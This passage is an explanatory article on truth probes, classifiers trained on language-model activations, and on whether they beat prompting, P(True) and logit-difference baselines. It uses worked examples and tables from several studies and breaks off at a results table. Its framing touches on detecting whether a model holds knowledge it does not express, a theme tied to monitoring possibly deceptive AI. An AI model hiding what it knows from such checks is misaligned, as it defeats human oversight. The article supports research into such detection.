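# Baselines for truth probes: do they beat asking the model or reading its output probabilities?

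## Truth probes and the baselines they are compared with

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. It takes some of the numbers the model computes while processing a text and turns them into a score for "true". A probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because a simpler method might do equally well on the same statements. One could ask the model whether each statement is true, or check how much probability it gives to the word "True". A classifier with no access to the model might also get the answers from the wording of the statements alone. These simpler methods are the baselines, and most of the argument over truth probes is about which of them a given probe has beaten.

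### From a statement to activations

A language model given the true statement "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Agadir" is rare enough that it probably becomes two or three tokens. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. The two models studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) each have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at every layer. This is about 130,000 numbers per token, and more than a million for the Agadir statement.

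In models of this type, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at "Agadir" therefore can't reflect the later word "Morocco", and up to the word "in" there is no claim yet to be true or false. Most probes therefore use the activation at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole statement, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a signal that appears at "Morocco" is not guaranteed to last to the end of the sentence, and they train a probe on all the tokens.

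After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then rescales the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "The city of Agadir is located in", a model that has learned some geography should give "Morocco" a high probability. After a complete statement, the probabilities are for whatever text might follow, so getting the model's verdict on the statement requires a prompt that asks for one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses a template with "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?", then the statement, then "Answer:". "TRUE" and "FALSE" are then candidates for the next token, and each has a probability. The model's verdict therefore depends on the choice of prompt, whereas a probe can be applied to the statement alone.

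### The linear probe

The standard probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights (one for each number in h), b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.4, 1.0) and a bias of −0.7. The sum is 1.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73. A probe on the models above does the same calculation with 4,096 weights. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies, which is why the phrase "truth direction" is common in this literature.

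The weights are learned from labelled examples. Azaria and Mitchell built theirs from tables of facts. A row gives a true sentence, and swapping in a value from another row gives a false one, which might place Agadir in Peru. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's set of city statements has the same form and contains 1,392 true statements, 1,358 false ones, and about as many again with "not" in them. The researcher runs every statement through the model, saves the activation at the chosen layer and token, and labels it 1 for true or 0 for false.

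Logistic regression, the usual training method, then searches for the weights that make the labels most probable. A true statement with score p incurs a penalty of −log p, and a false one a penalty of −log(1 − p). For the score of 0.73 above, the penalty would be 0.31 if the statement were true and 1.31 if it were false. Training adjusts w and b until the average penalty stops falling, and the language model does not change. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, find a direction without a search, by taking the difference between the average activations of the true and false statements.

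The probe is kept simple so that its success reflects what the model has computed. The activation is a fixed function of the text and the model's weights, so a powerful enough classifier could compute things from it that the model had not. A linear probe can compute little itself, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already done most of the computation. Some truth probes are still larger networks, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

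A probe has to be tested on statements it did not train on, but how much these differ from the training statements varies. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and, when they test on that same dataset, use the remaining 20%, so the training and test statements share a template and a topic. They also test whether probes transfer to datasets on other topics or with a different sentence structure. Azaria and Mitchell always hold out a whole topic. For example, they train a probe on animals, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, then test it on cities.

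The labels record what is true in the world, which may differ from what the model has stored. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false and would be labeled false in the probe's training data, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no information either way. They also warn that the probe's score lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model's information is evenly balanced or only that the probe is poor at separating statements of that kind.

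### Accuracy and AUROC

Most comparisons use accuracy or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, and it requires a threshold above which a score counts as "true". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, so it requires no threshold. An AUROC of 1.0 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost exactly reversed.

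The two can disagree badly. Here are four statements with invented scores from two imaginary detectors:

| Statement | Label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Agadir is located in Morocco | true | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The city of Mâcon is located in France | true | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador | false | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| The city of Agadir is located in Peru | false | 0.81 | 0.30 |

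With the threshold at 0.5, detector A labels all four statements true and gets two right, an accuracy of 50%. Detector B gets three right, or 75%. AUROC is the share of true-false pairs in which the detector scores the true statement higher. Detector A does so in all four pairs, so its AUROC is 1.0. Detector B does so only in the two pairs containing the statement that Agadir is in Morocco, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

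Detector A's only problem is its threshold, and moving that to 0.9 raises its accuracy to 100%. This is recalibration, which changes the threshold but not the order of the items. It cannot fix detector B, whose accuracy is at most 75% at any threshold. But detector A's perfect AUROC would be of little use to someone who had to use the detector today without labelled statements for finding the right threshold.

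Comparing a probe's AUROC with a model's accuracy is therefore close to meaningless, because we can't tell from the two numbers whether the difference comes from the ranking or from a badly placed cut-off. Below, a probe's lead is the amount by which its score exceeds a baseline's on the same measure and the same test items.

### Four kinds of baseline

It helps to sort the baselines by what they may use, since that determines what a probe's lead over them can rule out.

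The simplest baseline is the accuracy of the model's written answers when asked directly. The prompt can include no worked examples (zero-shot) or several labelled ones (few-shot). A probe that beats this baseline does more than recover the answers the model gives, at least with that prompt.

A second kind of baseline uses the model's output probabilities. For the question about Agadir, it measures how strongly the model favours "TRUE" over "FALSE", rather than which word the model would print. The measure can be a probability, P(True), or the difference between the two logits. If the probe also beats this baseline, a badly placed cut-off between the model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers cannot explain its lead.

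*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) relates a model's printed answer to its output probabilities when it must choose between two answer tokens. The printed word depends only on the sign of the logit difference, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden state. Each step can lose information about the truth but can't add any. The best possible predictor using the last hidden state therefore does at least as well as the best one using the logit difference, which does at least as well as the best one using only the printed word. So it is unsurprising when a probe beats the printed word, and more informative when it beats the logit difference. Real probes are not ideal predictors, and they sometimes do worse than these baselines.

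A third kind of baseline uses the same labelled data as the probe. A logistic regression probe may train on thousands of labelled statements, while a model answering a zero-shot question gets none. To make the comparison fairer, researchers can put labelled examples in the prompt, use them to fit a threshold for the model's own scores, or train the model further on them, as Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) did with the older model GPT2-XL in *Cognitive Dissonance*. This matters because a probe can learn the task from its labels, including the dataset makers' habits in deciding what counts as true. If the probe beats a baseline given the same labels, the labels alone can't explain its lead.

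The last kind of baseline uses nothing the model has learned. Bao and colleagues keep the model's architecture, replace its weights with random numbers and train the same probe on the resulting activations. Another version, the text-only baseline, doesn't use the model at all. The one in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses n-grams, which are short runs of adjacent words. If the false locations in a dataset came from only a few countries, including Peru, a classifier could score every sentence ending in "Peru" as less likely to be true without any information about where Agadir is, and so could a probe. If a probe beats baselines of this kind, surface wording and the classifier's own fitting power can't fully explain its performance.

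Some published baselines belong to more than one kind. Marks and Tegmark's few-shot baseline puts labelled statements in the prompt, reads the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", and sets the cut-off so that half the test statements are classified as true. The output probabilities, the few labels and the knowledge that the test set is balanced make this baseline much harder to beat than simply asking the model whether a statement is true.

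### Two questions

One reason to compare a probe with these baselines is practical: to find out which is the better detector. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, had in mind a classifier that runs beside the model and flags or deletes false sentences as they appear. For that purpose, the source of the probe's advantage hardly matters. Even if the advantage comes entirely from training on labels, the probe is still the better detector, provided that labels are easy to get and the advantage holds up on the statements the probe will be used on.

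The other question is whether the model holds information about what is true that its answers do not show. The probe papers of 2022 and 2023 focused on this. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) described their aim as finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say". They had reason to expect a gap, because a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions even where it also represents the truth. Azaria and Mitchell gave a more mechanical reason. A model writes one token at a time and cannot take any back, so once it has produced "Pluto is the smallest", it has few true ways to finish the sentence, whatever information it holds about Pluto.

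Testing whether a model knows more than it expresses requires a definition of "know", and the available definitions are operational. Villuri and colleagues count a model as knowing something to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the hidden states, and as expressing it to the degree that one can predict it from the answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score ranks answers better than any score computed from its output probabilities. A misplaced cut-off is enough to make a model know more than it expresses under the first definition, but not under the second.

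The practical question and the question about knowledge can have different answers for the same probe. A probe might win easily because its labels taught it where the dataset separates true from false, even though the model's output probabilities already rank every statement correctly. Or it might be less accurate than the model overall but correctly classify some statements the model gets wrong. An average over the whole test set would hide those statements, which would interest anyone looking for information the model has but doesn't output.

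## Asking the model: zero-shot and few-shot prompts

To ask a model whether a statement is true, researchers must choose how to word the question, which labels to offer, how to turn the output into a verdict, and whether to include worked examples. They make these choices differently, and the same model can score near chance or far above it as a result. A probe's lead over prompting therefore depends on the prompt it was compared with.

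### From a question to a verdict

Prompts usually start from a template, a fixed text with a gap for the statement. For the claim that Paris is in France, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* has the TRUE-or-FALSE question quoted earlier and two other versions, which begin "Is the following correct?" and "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" The last question is odd because its literal answer is yes whether or not Paris is in France.

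The template also has to suit the model. A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned or chat model has also been trained to respond to requests and takes its input in the form of a conversation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested both kinds and wrote separate templates for them.

The labels can be words, such as "true" and "false", or letters and numbers that stand for those words. The prompt in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) is a multiple-choice question in which A stands for correct and B for incorrect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad offer six numbered options. Option 1 is true, option 2 is false, and options 3 and 4 both count as "neither". Options 5 and 6 are meant to catch a model that isn't following the instructions. Option 5, for instance, describes the statement as true, false and neither at once.

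To get a verdict, a researcher can let the model write freely and look for a label in its text. A quicker method is to compare the probabilities of the label tokens at the point where the answer should begin and choose the most likely one. This is the label the model would most probably print, if it prints one of them.

A model asked to choose between A and B may put most of its probability on other tokens. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.6% and B 0.4%, and spreads the other 99% over tokens that are not labels. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* divides the probability of A by the total for A and B, which gives a score of 0.6, on the "correct" side of the halfway mark. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad would count the same output as an abstention, because most of the probability is outside the answers they accept. The base version of Mistral-7B abstained on every statement in all three of their datasets.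 When they compare prompt wordings, they weight each model's score by the share of statements it answered, so a model can't do well by answering only a few.

Worked examples show the model what form the answer should take and give it a few of the dataset's labels. Azaria and Mitchell used three or five examples from the same topic as the test statement, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* used six.

Examples in the prompt can also help a probe. Bao and colleagues put them before the MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and TriviaQA (trivia questions) items that their probes judged. This generally raised the probes' accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, and on MMLU, wrong answers in some of the examples made almost no difference. Comparing a few-shot prompt with a probe on the bare statement therefore gives the prompt some help that the probe could also have had.

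### Why small changes of wording matter

The logits of "TRUE" and "FALSE" depend on the statement and on the rest of the prompt, including the phrasing of the question and the order of the options. As a simplification, suppose the logit difference is the sum of a contribution from the statement, +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and a contribution from the rest of the prompt. If the prompt contributes +0.2, the totals are +1.2 for a true statement and −0.8 for a false one, and the model judges both correctly. If another wording contributes +1.5, the totals are +2.5 and +0.5, so the model answers "TRUE" to both. Accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, even though the statements contribute the same amounts as before. In real models, a new wording can also change how much the statement contributes.

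This is probably why models so often overpredict one label, and why the favoured label varies. OPT-6.7b, the base model that Azaria and Mitchell prompted, tended to give more probability to "true". Many of the models Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested favoured "false". Given statements about which drugs treat which conditions, the base Llama-3-8B labelled 92% of the false ones false, but also 67% of the true ones.

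Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tried three wordings of the prompt on every model. The original has the model judge whether a statement is "correct" or "incorrect", another uses "true" and "false", and the third changes which number stands for which option. The wording changed the scores considerably in some cases, especially for the Qwen models, though they had expected it to matter little. On statements about cities, renumbering the options seemed to make chat models do worse. Marks and Tegmark found that results depended heavily on which examples they put in the prompt. A prompting score from a single wording therefore has an error of unknown size.

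### Azaria and Mitchell's comparison

The scores that did most to make prompting look ineffective come from Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper. They used 6,084 statements on six topics and tested their probe, a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, on each held-out topic in turn, averaging over three training runs. They did this with activations from five layers of OPT-6.7b, then repeated the tests with LLaMA2-7b.

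When they asked OPT without giving it examples, its accuracy never exceeded 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then added three or five labelled examples to the prompt. To correct for the model's lean towards "true", they divided the probability of "true" by the probability of "false" and counted a statement as true if this ratio was above the average. They also trained a network of the same design as the probe on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the probe at its best layer.

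| Topic | Probe on OPT-6.7b | BERT classifier | OPT-6.7b, 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| Inventions | 72.7 | 55.4 | 48.0 |
| Chemical elements | 62.0 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| Animals | 60.6 | 52.3 | 56.5 |
| Companies | 81.2 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| Scientific facts | 68.2 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| Average | 71.0 | 54.3 | 53.7 |

Five examples gave almost the same results as three. The few-shot prompt's best score on any topic was 56.9%, which the paper's text gives as 56%. Azaria and Mitchell also compared the probability the model gave a statement after "It is true that" with the probability it gave the same statement after "It is false that". This method did slightly better, averaging 55.9% and reaching 68.8% on companies.

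The probe beats the prompt by 17 points on average, but by only about 4 on animals and 5 on elements. Its 71% also comes from the best of five layers, which the researchers could identify only from the test results; the last layer gave 64%. The paper's headline figure of 83% is for LLaMA2-7b, but Azaria and Mitchell ran the few-shot prompts only on OPT, so it shouldn't be compared with the prompt's 54%.

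They also tested 245 statements that OPT had written, about half of them true. On these, few-shot prompting had an AUROC of 0.48, and the probe reached 0.76 at its best layer. The 0.48 is more informative than the low accuracies because it means that OPT's answers ranked true statements above false ones no better than chance. Correcting its lean towards "true" would therefore not have helped.

Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models have an internal representation of whether a statement is accurate. The comparison suggests that OPT's activations carry information about truth that its answers to these prompts lack. But OPT was a base model, and another result in the paper suggests that accuracy depends heavily on which model is asked. Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the same 245 statements from OPT, 30 at a time, and told it to copy each one and label it true or false. GPT-4 got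 84.4% right, while the probe on OPT got at most 71%, even after they had used 30% of the statements to choose its threshold.

### A baseline tuned to do well

Marks and Tegmark put more effort into their prompt. In the first version of their paper, which studied the base model LLaMA-13B, they tried several numbers of examples on their city statements and settled on five. They then made five prompts with examples drawn at random from the dataset under test, and reported the best result. Their cut-off labelled half of the statements true, which matched the makeup of most of their datasets. The later version, on LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, uses the same approach.

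The setup favours the prompt, which contains examples from the dataset it is tested on, while the transfer probes trained on other datasets. Picking the best of five prompts by their results also gives an optimistic score. Marks and Tegmark still found the baseline "surprisingly weak", and their probes often transferred well. On LLaMA-13B, every probe trained only on number comparisons, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", was at least 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. For the later models, *How High Is 0.6?* reports 97% accuracy on that transfer at both 13 and 70 billion parameters.

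Moving the threshold raised the prompt's accuracy by only a few percentage points, so a badly placed threshold was not its main problem. The five examples may already have corrected most of the model's bias toward one answer, however. The answers did carry some information about truth. In a separate experiment, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-13B a five-example prompt about Spanish words and compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". On average, the probability of "TRUE" was 0.55 higher than that of "FALSE" after a true statement and 0.45 lower after a false one.

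Marks and Tegmark took the gap between the probes and the prompt as a sign that features other than truth influence the model's output. That is plausible, since a base model's next word depends on much more than whether a statement is true. But the probes pick up other features too. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right only 7% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on the 70-billion one. At 7%, the probe was wrong almost every time, so it had presumably learned something about the order or size of the numbers. Marks and Tegmark also cite Levinstein and Herrmann's (2023) finding that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not". A few-shot prompt with examples from the right dataset is much less prone to this kind of reversal.

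### When "neither" is a possible answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reported that common probing methods can do worse than zero-shot prompting. They tested 16 models, seven base and nine chat, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of statements, about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Besides true and false statements, each set includes some about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", for which the correct label is "neither".

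They score each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than random:

MCC = (c·s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²))

Here, s is the number of statements, c is the number of correct verdicts, tₖ is the number of statements in class k, and pₖ is the number of times the method predicted class k.

One of the probes they tested is Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probe, which trains only on true and false statements. To let it answer "neither", they added conformal prediction, a rule that uses a separate set of true and false statements to work out which scores are typical of each class, aiming to cover 90% of them. The rule labels a statement "neither" if its score fits neither class or both.

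The rule identifies few of the invented statements. On cities, with the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe labelled about 90% of the true statements true and 91% of the false ones false, and it confused the two only 2% of the time. But it labelled 66% of the invented statements false and another 7% true. Zero-shot prompting of the same model labelled 93% of the invented statements "neither", but also gave that label to about 40% of the true and false ones.

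We can estimate how much the third class lowers the probe's score by calculating the MCC of an imaginary probe that always separates true from false but never answers "neither". The city set has 2,768 true, 2,732 false and 1,752 invented statements, so this probe labels 5,500 of 7,252 correctly. Its MCC is 0.66 if it labels half of the invented statements true and half false, and 0.68 if it labels them all false. The table compares these scores with those of the real methods, averaged over the 16 models. The last column is Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, which trains on all three classes and on every token of the statement.

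| Statements | Zero-shot prompt | Mean-difference probe, last token | Imaginary perfect true/false probe | Three-class probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.96 |
| Drugs | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.79 |
| Words | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.87 |

On cities, the mean-difference probe scores about as well as a flawless true/false probe would, so the third class accounts for nearly all of its shortfall. The third class accounts for about half of the shortfall on drugs and most of it on words. The rest comes mainly from the probe confusing true with false and from the added rule labeling some true and false statements "neither".

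Even with this handicap, the mean-difference probe beats the prompt on average. In the published scores, it loses in only one of the 48 combinations of model and dataset: on cities with the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, prompting scored 0.82 and the probe 0.73. But the published scores may understate how well prompting does. For the chat version of Gemma-2-9B on cities, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list an MCC of 0.59, but their breakdown of the same model's verdicts implies about 0.80, which would equal the probe's score. The comparison also favors the probes by using the best layer for each model.

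The clear defeats come from a different test, in which the probe scores every token in the statement, including "The" and "city", and the highest-scoring token decides the label. The mean-difference probe was trained only on last tokens, and its average MCC falls below 0.1 on all three datasets. The third class has little to do with this result. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad defend the test by arguing that in ordinary text nobody knows in advance where a claim ends, and that prompting doesn't need this information. This is a real difficulty for probes on running text, but each prompt in their experiment contains a single statement that the researchers have already isolated, so prompting doesn't require finding the claim either.

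The three-class probe does far better than the prompt in every comparison, and it keeps most of its advantage on datasets it was not trained on. After training on cities, for example, it averaged 0.62 on drugs and 0.63 on words. Some of that lead may come from recognising made-up names, which requires no information about what is true.

### Do the weak scores of 2023 still hold?

Truth probes mostly don't beat asking the model when the model is instruction-tuned and the facts are well known. The chat version of Gemma-2-9B, asked without examples, labelled 98% of the true city statements true and 97% of the false ones false. For the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, the figures were 93% and 98%. These models chose from six options, yet did far better than OPT did with two labels and worked examples. Azaria and Mitchell used different statements, but theirs also included simple claims about cities,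 on which OPT with the few-shot prompt got 54%.

Scores are still weak for base models and on harder material. Base models averaged an MCC of 0.30 on cities, against 0.55 for chat models, although the base versions of Qwen-2.5 did as well as many chat models. On the word statements, the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B labelled 60% of the true ones and 54% of the false ones correctly, hardly better than OPT in 2023. The chat version of Gemma-2-9B got 76% and 70% right. A small model may not have learned whether "corsage" is a synonym of "nosegay", in which case no prompt would help.

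In all of these comparisons, the models are small by 2026 standards and answer without reasoning first. Reasoning might help little with a simple fact about a city, which the model either recalls or doesn't. It could help more with statements that take several steps to check, because the model may not have worked out the answer by the statement's last token. In those cases, a prompt that allows reasoning could beat any probe on that token. We therefore can't tell from the leads reported above how a probe would compare with a strong model that can reason first.

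### What a lead over prompting shows

Even if a probe beats a prompt on the same statements, the GPT-4 result suggests that asking a stronger model could work better than either.

A probe's lead over a prompt is much weaker evidence that the model knows something it doesn't express. The lead may come from the probe's extra labels, from a prompt that pushed the model towards one label, or from a model that never learned to answer questions in the prompt's format. Trying several wordings and adding worked examples makes the last two less likely, so Marks and Tegmark's tuned prompt is a better test of what the model has stored than a single untuned prompt.

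A probe's lead over prompting can be misleading when the model fails to give usable answers, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's results for two versions of Mistral-7B show. On the cities dataset, the mean-difference probe scored 0.68 on the base version and 0.72 on the chat version, so the activations seem to separate the statements about equally well in both. Prompting scored 0.00 on the base version, which never gave a usable answer, and 0.44 on the chat version. The probe's lead was therefore 0.68 on the base version but only 0.28 on the chat version. Training a model for conversation is unlikely to teach it where many cities are, so most of the difference probably comes from the chat version having learned how to answer the question.

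## Reading the model's output probabilities

A model that answers "TRUE" to every statement in a balanced test scores 50%, but its output probabilities may still mostly rank true statements above false ones, as the scores of the imaginary detector A did. A probe that beats this model's answers may have found only information that the probabilities already contain. In the most detailed test of this possibility, from 2026, most of the probe's lead over the answers disappeared when the researchers compared the probe with the probabilities instead.

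### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), the measure that many later studies use. Their prompt gives a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model then gives to option A. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to find out whether their models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, could judge answers, including their own.

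The largest model did well on true/false items made from existing multiple-choice questions. Its P(True) was well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the answers it rated near 70% were correct. It was overconfident only near 0 and 1. Models did worse at judging their own answers. Without worked examples, P(True) for these answers was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration. It only slightly improved the AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones.

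The normalised form, which *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* uses, counts only the two options:

normalised P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Normalising can change which of two statements ranks higher. Suppose a model gives A ("True") a probability of 0.30 and B ("False") 0.10 after one statement, and gives both 0.40 after another. The second statement has the higher raw P(True), but the first has the higher normalised score, 0.75 against 0.50. The normalised score seems the better measure here, since "True" is more probable than "False" only after the first statement.

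### The logit difference

The normalised score has a simple relation to the logits. If z(A) is the logit for A, its probability is e^z(A) divided by a sum over the whole vocabulary. The same sum appears in the probability of B, so it cancels out, leaving

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z(A) − z(B)))) = σ(z(A) − z(B))

The quantity in the last bracket is the logit difference. A difference of 0 gives a normalised P(True) of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12. Because the sigmoid function is strictly increasing, ranking statements by logit difference or by normalised P(True) gives the same order and therefore the same AUROC.

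The model computes each logit by multiplying the last hidden state by a fixed list of weights for that token and adding up the products. The logit difference, which we can call m, is therefore also a weighted sum:

m = u · h, where u = u(A) − u(B)

Here h is the last hidden state and u(A) and u(B) are the weights for the two tokens. This is the formula for a linear probe without its constant, but the weights come from the model's own training and apply only to the last layer, and the researcher can influence the result only through the prompt. With a probe, the researcher fits the weights to labelled statements and can try every layer. A probe's lead over the logit difference comes from the labels and the choice of layer.

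The logits of all tokens contain much more information than those of the two labels alone. *The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied models that take both images and text, and trained a linear classifier on all the logits for the first token of the reply, about 32,000 numbers in one model. On tasks including recognising questions that the image could not answer and questions that described the image wrongly, it did as well as or better than a classifier trained on the hidden states. Every logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, so a weighted sum of logits is one too. Because there are many more tokens than numbers in the hidden state, the logits normally preserve everything that a linear classifier could use. A classifier trained on all the logits is therefore another form of probe on the last layer, and is likely to perform similarly. The logit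 difference between two fixed tokens is a simpler baseline because it involves no training.

### Answer likelihood

Answer likelihood, written P(a|q), is the probability that the model would produce a particular answer to a question. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. If a model gives "George" a probability of 0.40 and then "Washington" 0.95, the likelihood of "George Washington" is 0.38.

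A correct answer can have a low likelihood because the model spreads its probability over several ways of phrasing it. For example, Kadavath and colleagues note that a model could answer "Washington" or give a longer answer that calls him the first US president. Long answers also tend to have lower likelihoods than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. P(True) avoids both problems by showing the model the answer and asking whether it is true. On the factual questions that Gekhman and colleagues studied, P(True) did better than the other scores based on output probabilities in every setting, although a probe did better still.

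### Ranking errors and threshold errors

A model choosing between "True" and "False" answers "True" when the logit difference is above zero. Its wrong answers can therefore come from a poor ranking, as with detector B, or from a badly placed threshold, as with detector A. In the invented example below, most of the errors come from the threshold.

| Statement | Logit difference | Normalised P(True) | Answer at threshold 0 | Verdict at threshold 3.5 |
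|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5.1 | 0.994 | True | True |
| True | 4.6 | 0.990 | True | True |
| True | 3.9 | 0.980 | True | True |
| False | 4.1 | 0.984 | True | True |
| False | 3.2 | 0.961 | True | False |
| False | 2.8 | 0.943 | True | False |

The model answers "True" to all six statements and gets 50% right. The true statement has the higher logit difference in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The exception is the pair with a true statement at 3.9 and a false one at 4.1. A threshold of 3.5 gets five of the six statements right, which is the most any threshold can get.

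The average logit difference is 3.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.85, so the average is 4.6 standard deviations above the model's default threshold. This number, the offset, is a convenient measure of how badly placed the threshold is.

We chose the threshold of 3.5 by looking at the labels, so 5 out of 6 is an optimistic score. A researcher who had no labels but knew that half the statements were true could set the threshold at the median, 4.0, and would get four right. A fair test has to set the threshold using other statements.

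Changing the temperature means dividing all the logits by the same number. Moving the threshold can change the model's answers, but changing the temperature doesn't. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further on human preferences gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. In the example, that temperature would reduce the logit differences to between 1.1 and 2.0. The model would look less confident, but the differences would still be above zero, so it would answer "True" six times as before.

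### Where the offset comes from

Other studies have found models that lean towards one answer, though which answer varies. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with a question, as people do in surveys. The models tended to reply "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

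The probability of an answer token can also reflect several preferences. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the verdict on the proposition from a preference for the word "yes" or "no" and a preference for whichever option comes first. The study varied these independently in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer. The questions were moral dilemmas, which have no agreed truth labels, but the usual P(True) prompt mixes the same preferences, since "(A)" stands for "True" and is also the first option.

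A new threshold can cancel such a preference if the preference adds the same amount to every logit difference, but not if it is stronger for some statements than for others. Researchers have to measure how much of a model's error a new threshold can correct.

### A task with a one-word answer

Villuri and colleagues made that measurement in September 2026, using the task of deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. They used 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 arguments. The prompt lists the premises, states a candidate conclusion and asks for a one-word answer, YES or NO. Each argument appears once with its valid conclusion and once with a foil, a conclusion that does not follow, which gives 1,200 trials.

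Each foil differs from the valid conclusion by one change of meaning. In 527 of the 600, the change turns a positive claim into a negative one or the reverse. Others replace a person or thing with another from the premises, or swap parts of the sentence. For example, the valid conclusion that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested becomes a claim, in the same words, that the module builds and the application counts as tested. Because a language model wrote these foils, although under strict rules and with an independent check, the researchers also made 503 more using fixed rules and no language model.

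They trained a logistic regression probe on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until each of the 30 had been the test structure once. Each time they chose the layer using only the training structures, so the probe's score doesn't benefit from picking the best layer on the test set, as several scores in the previous section do. Valid and invalid conclusions were equally common in every structure, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the structure.

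The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200 trials and all 503 extra foils, and changing the order of the options made no difference. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, but its logit difference had an AUROC of 0.887, and the probe's was 0.964. The average logit difference was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, as in the six-statement example, and all 1,200 differences were positive.

The table shows how the results changed with size. A free-form answer is whatever the model writes. In a forced choice, the researchers compare only the logits for YES and NO.

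| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Logit difference, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the logit difference | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Logit difference with a fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

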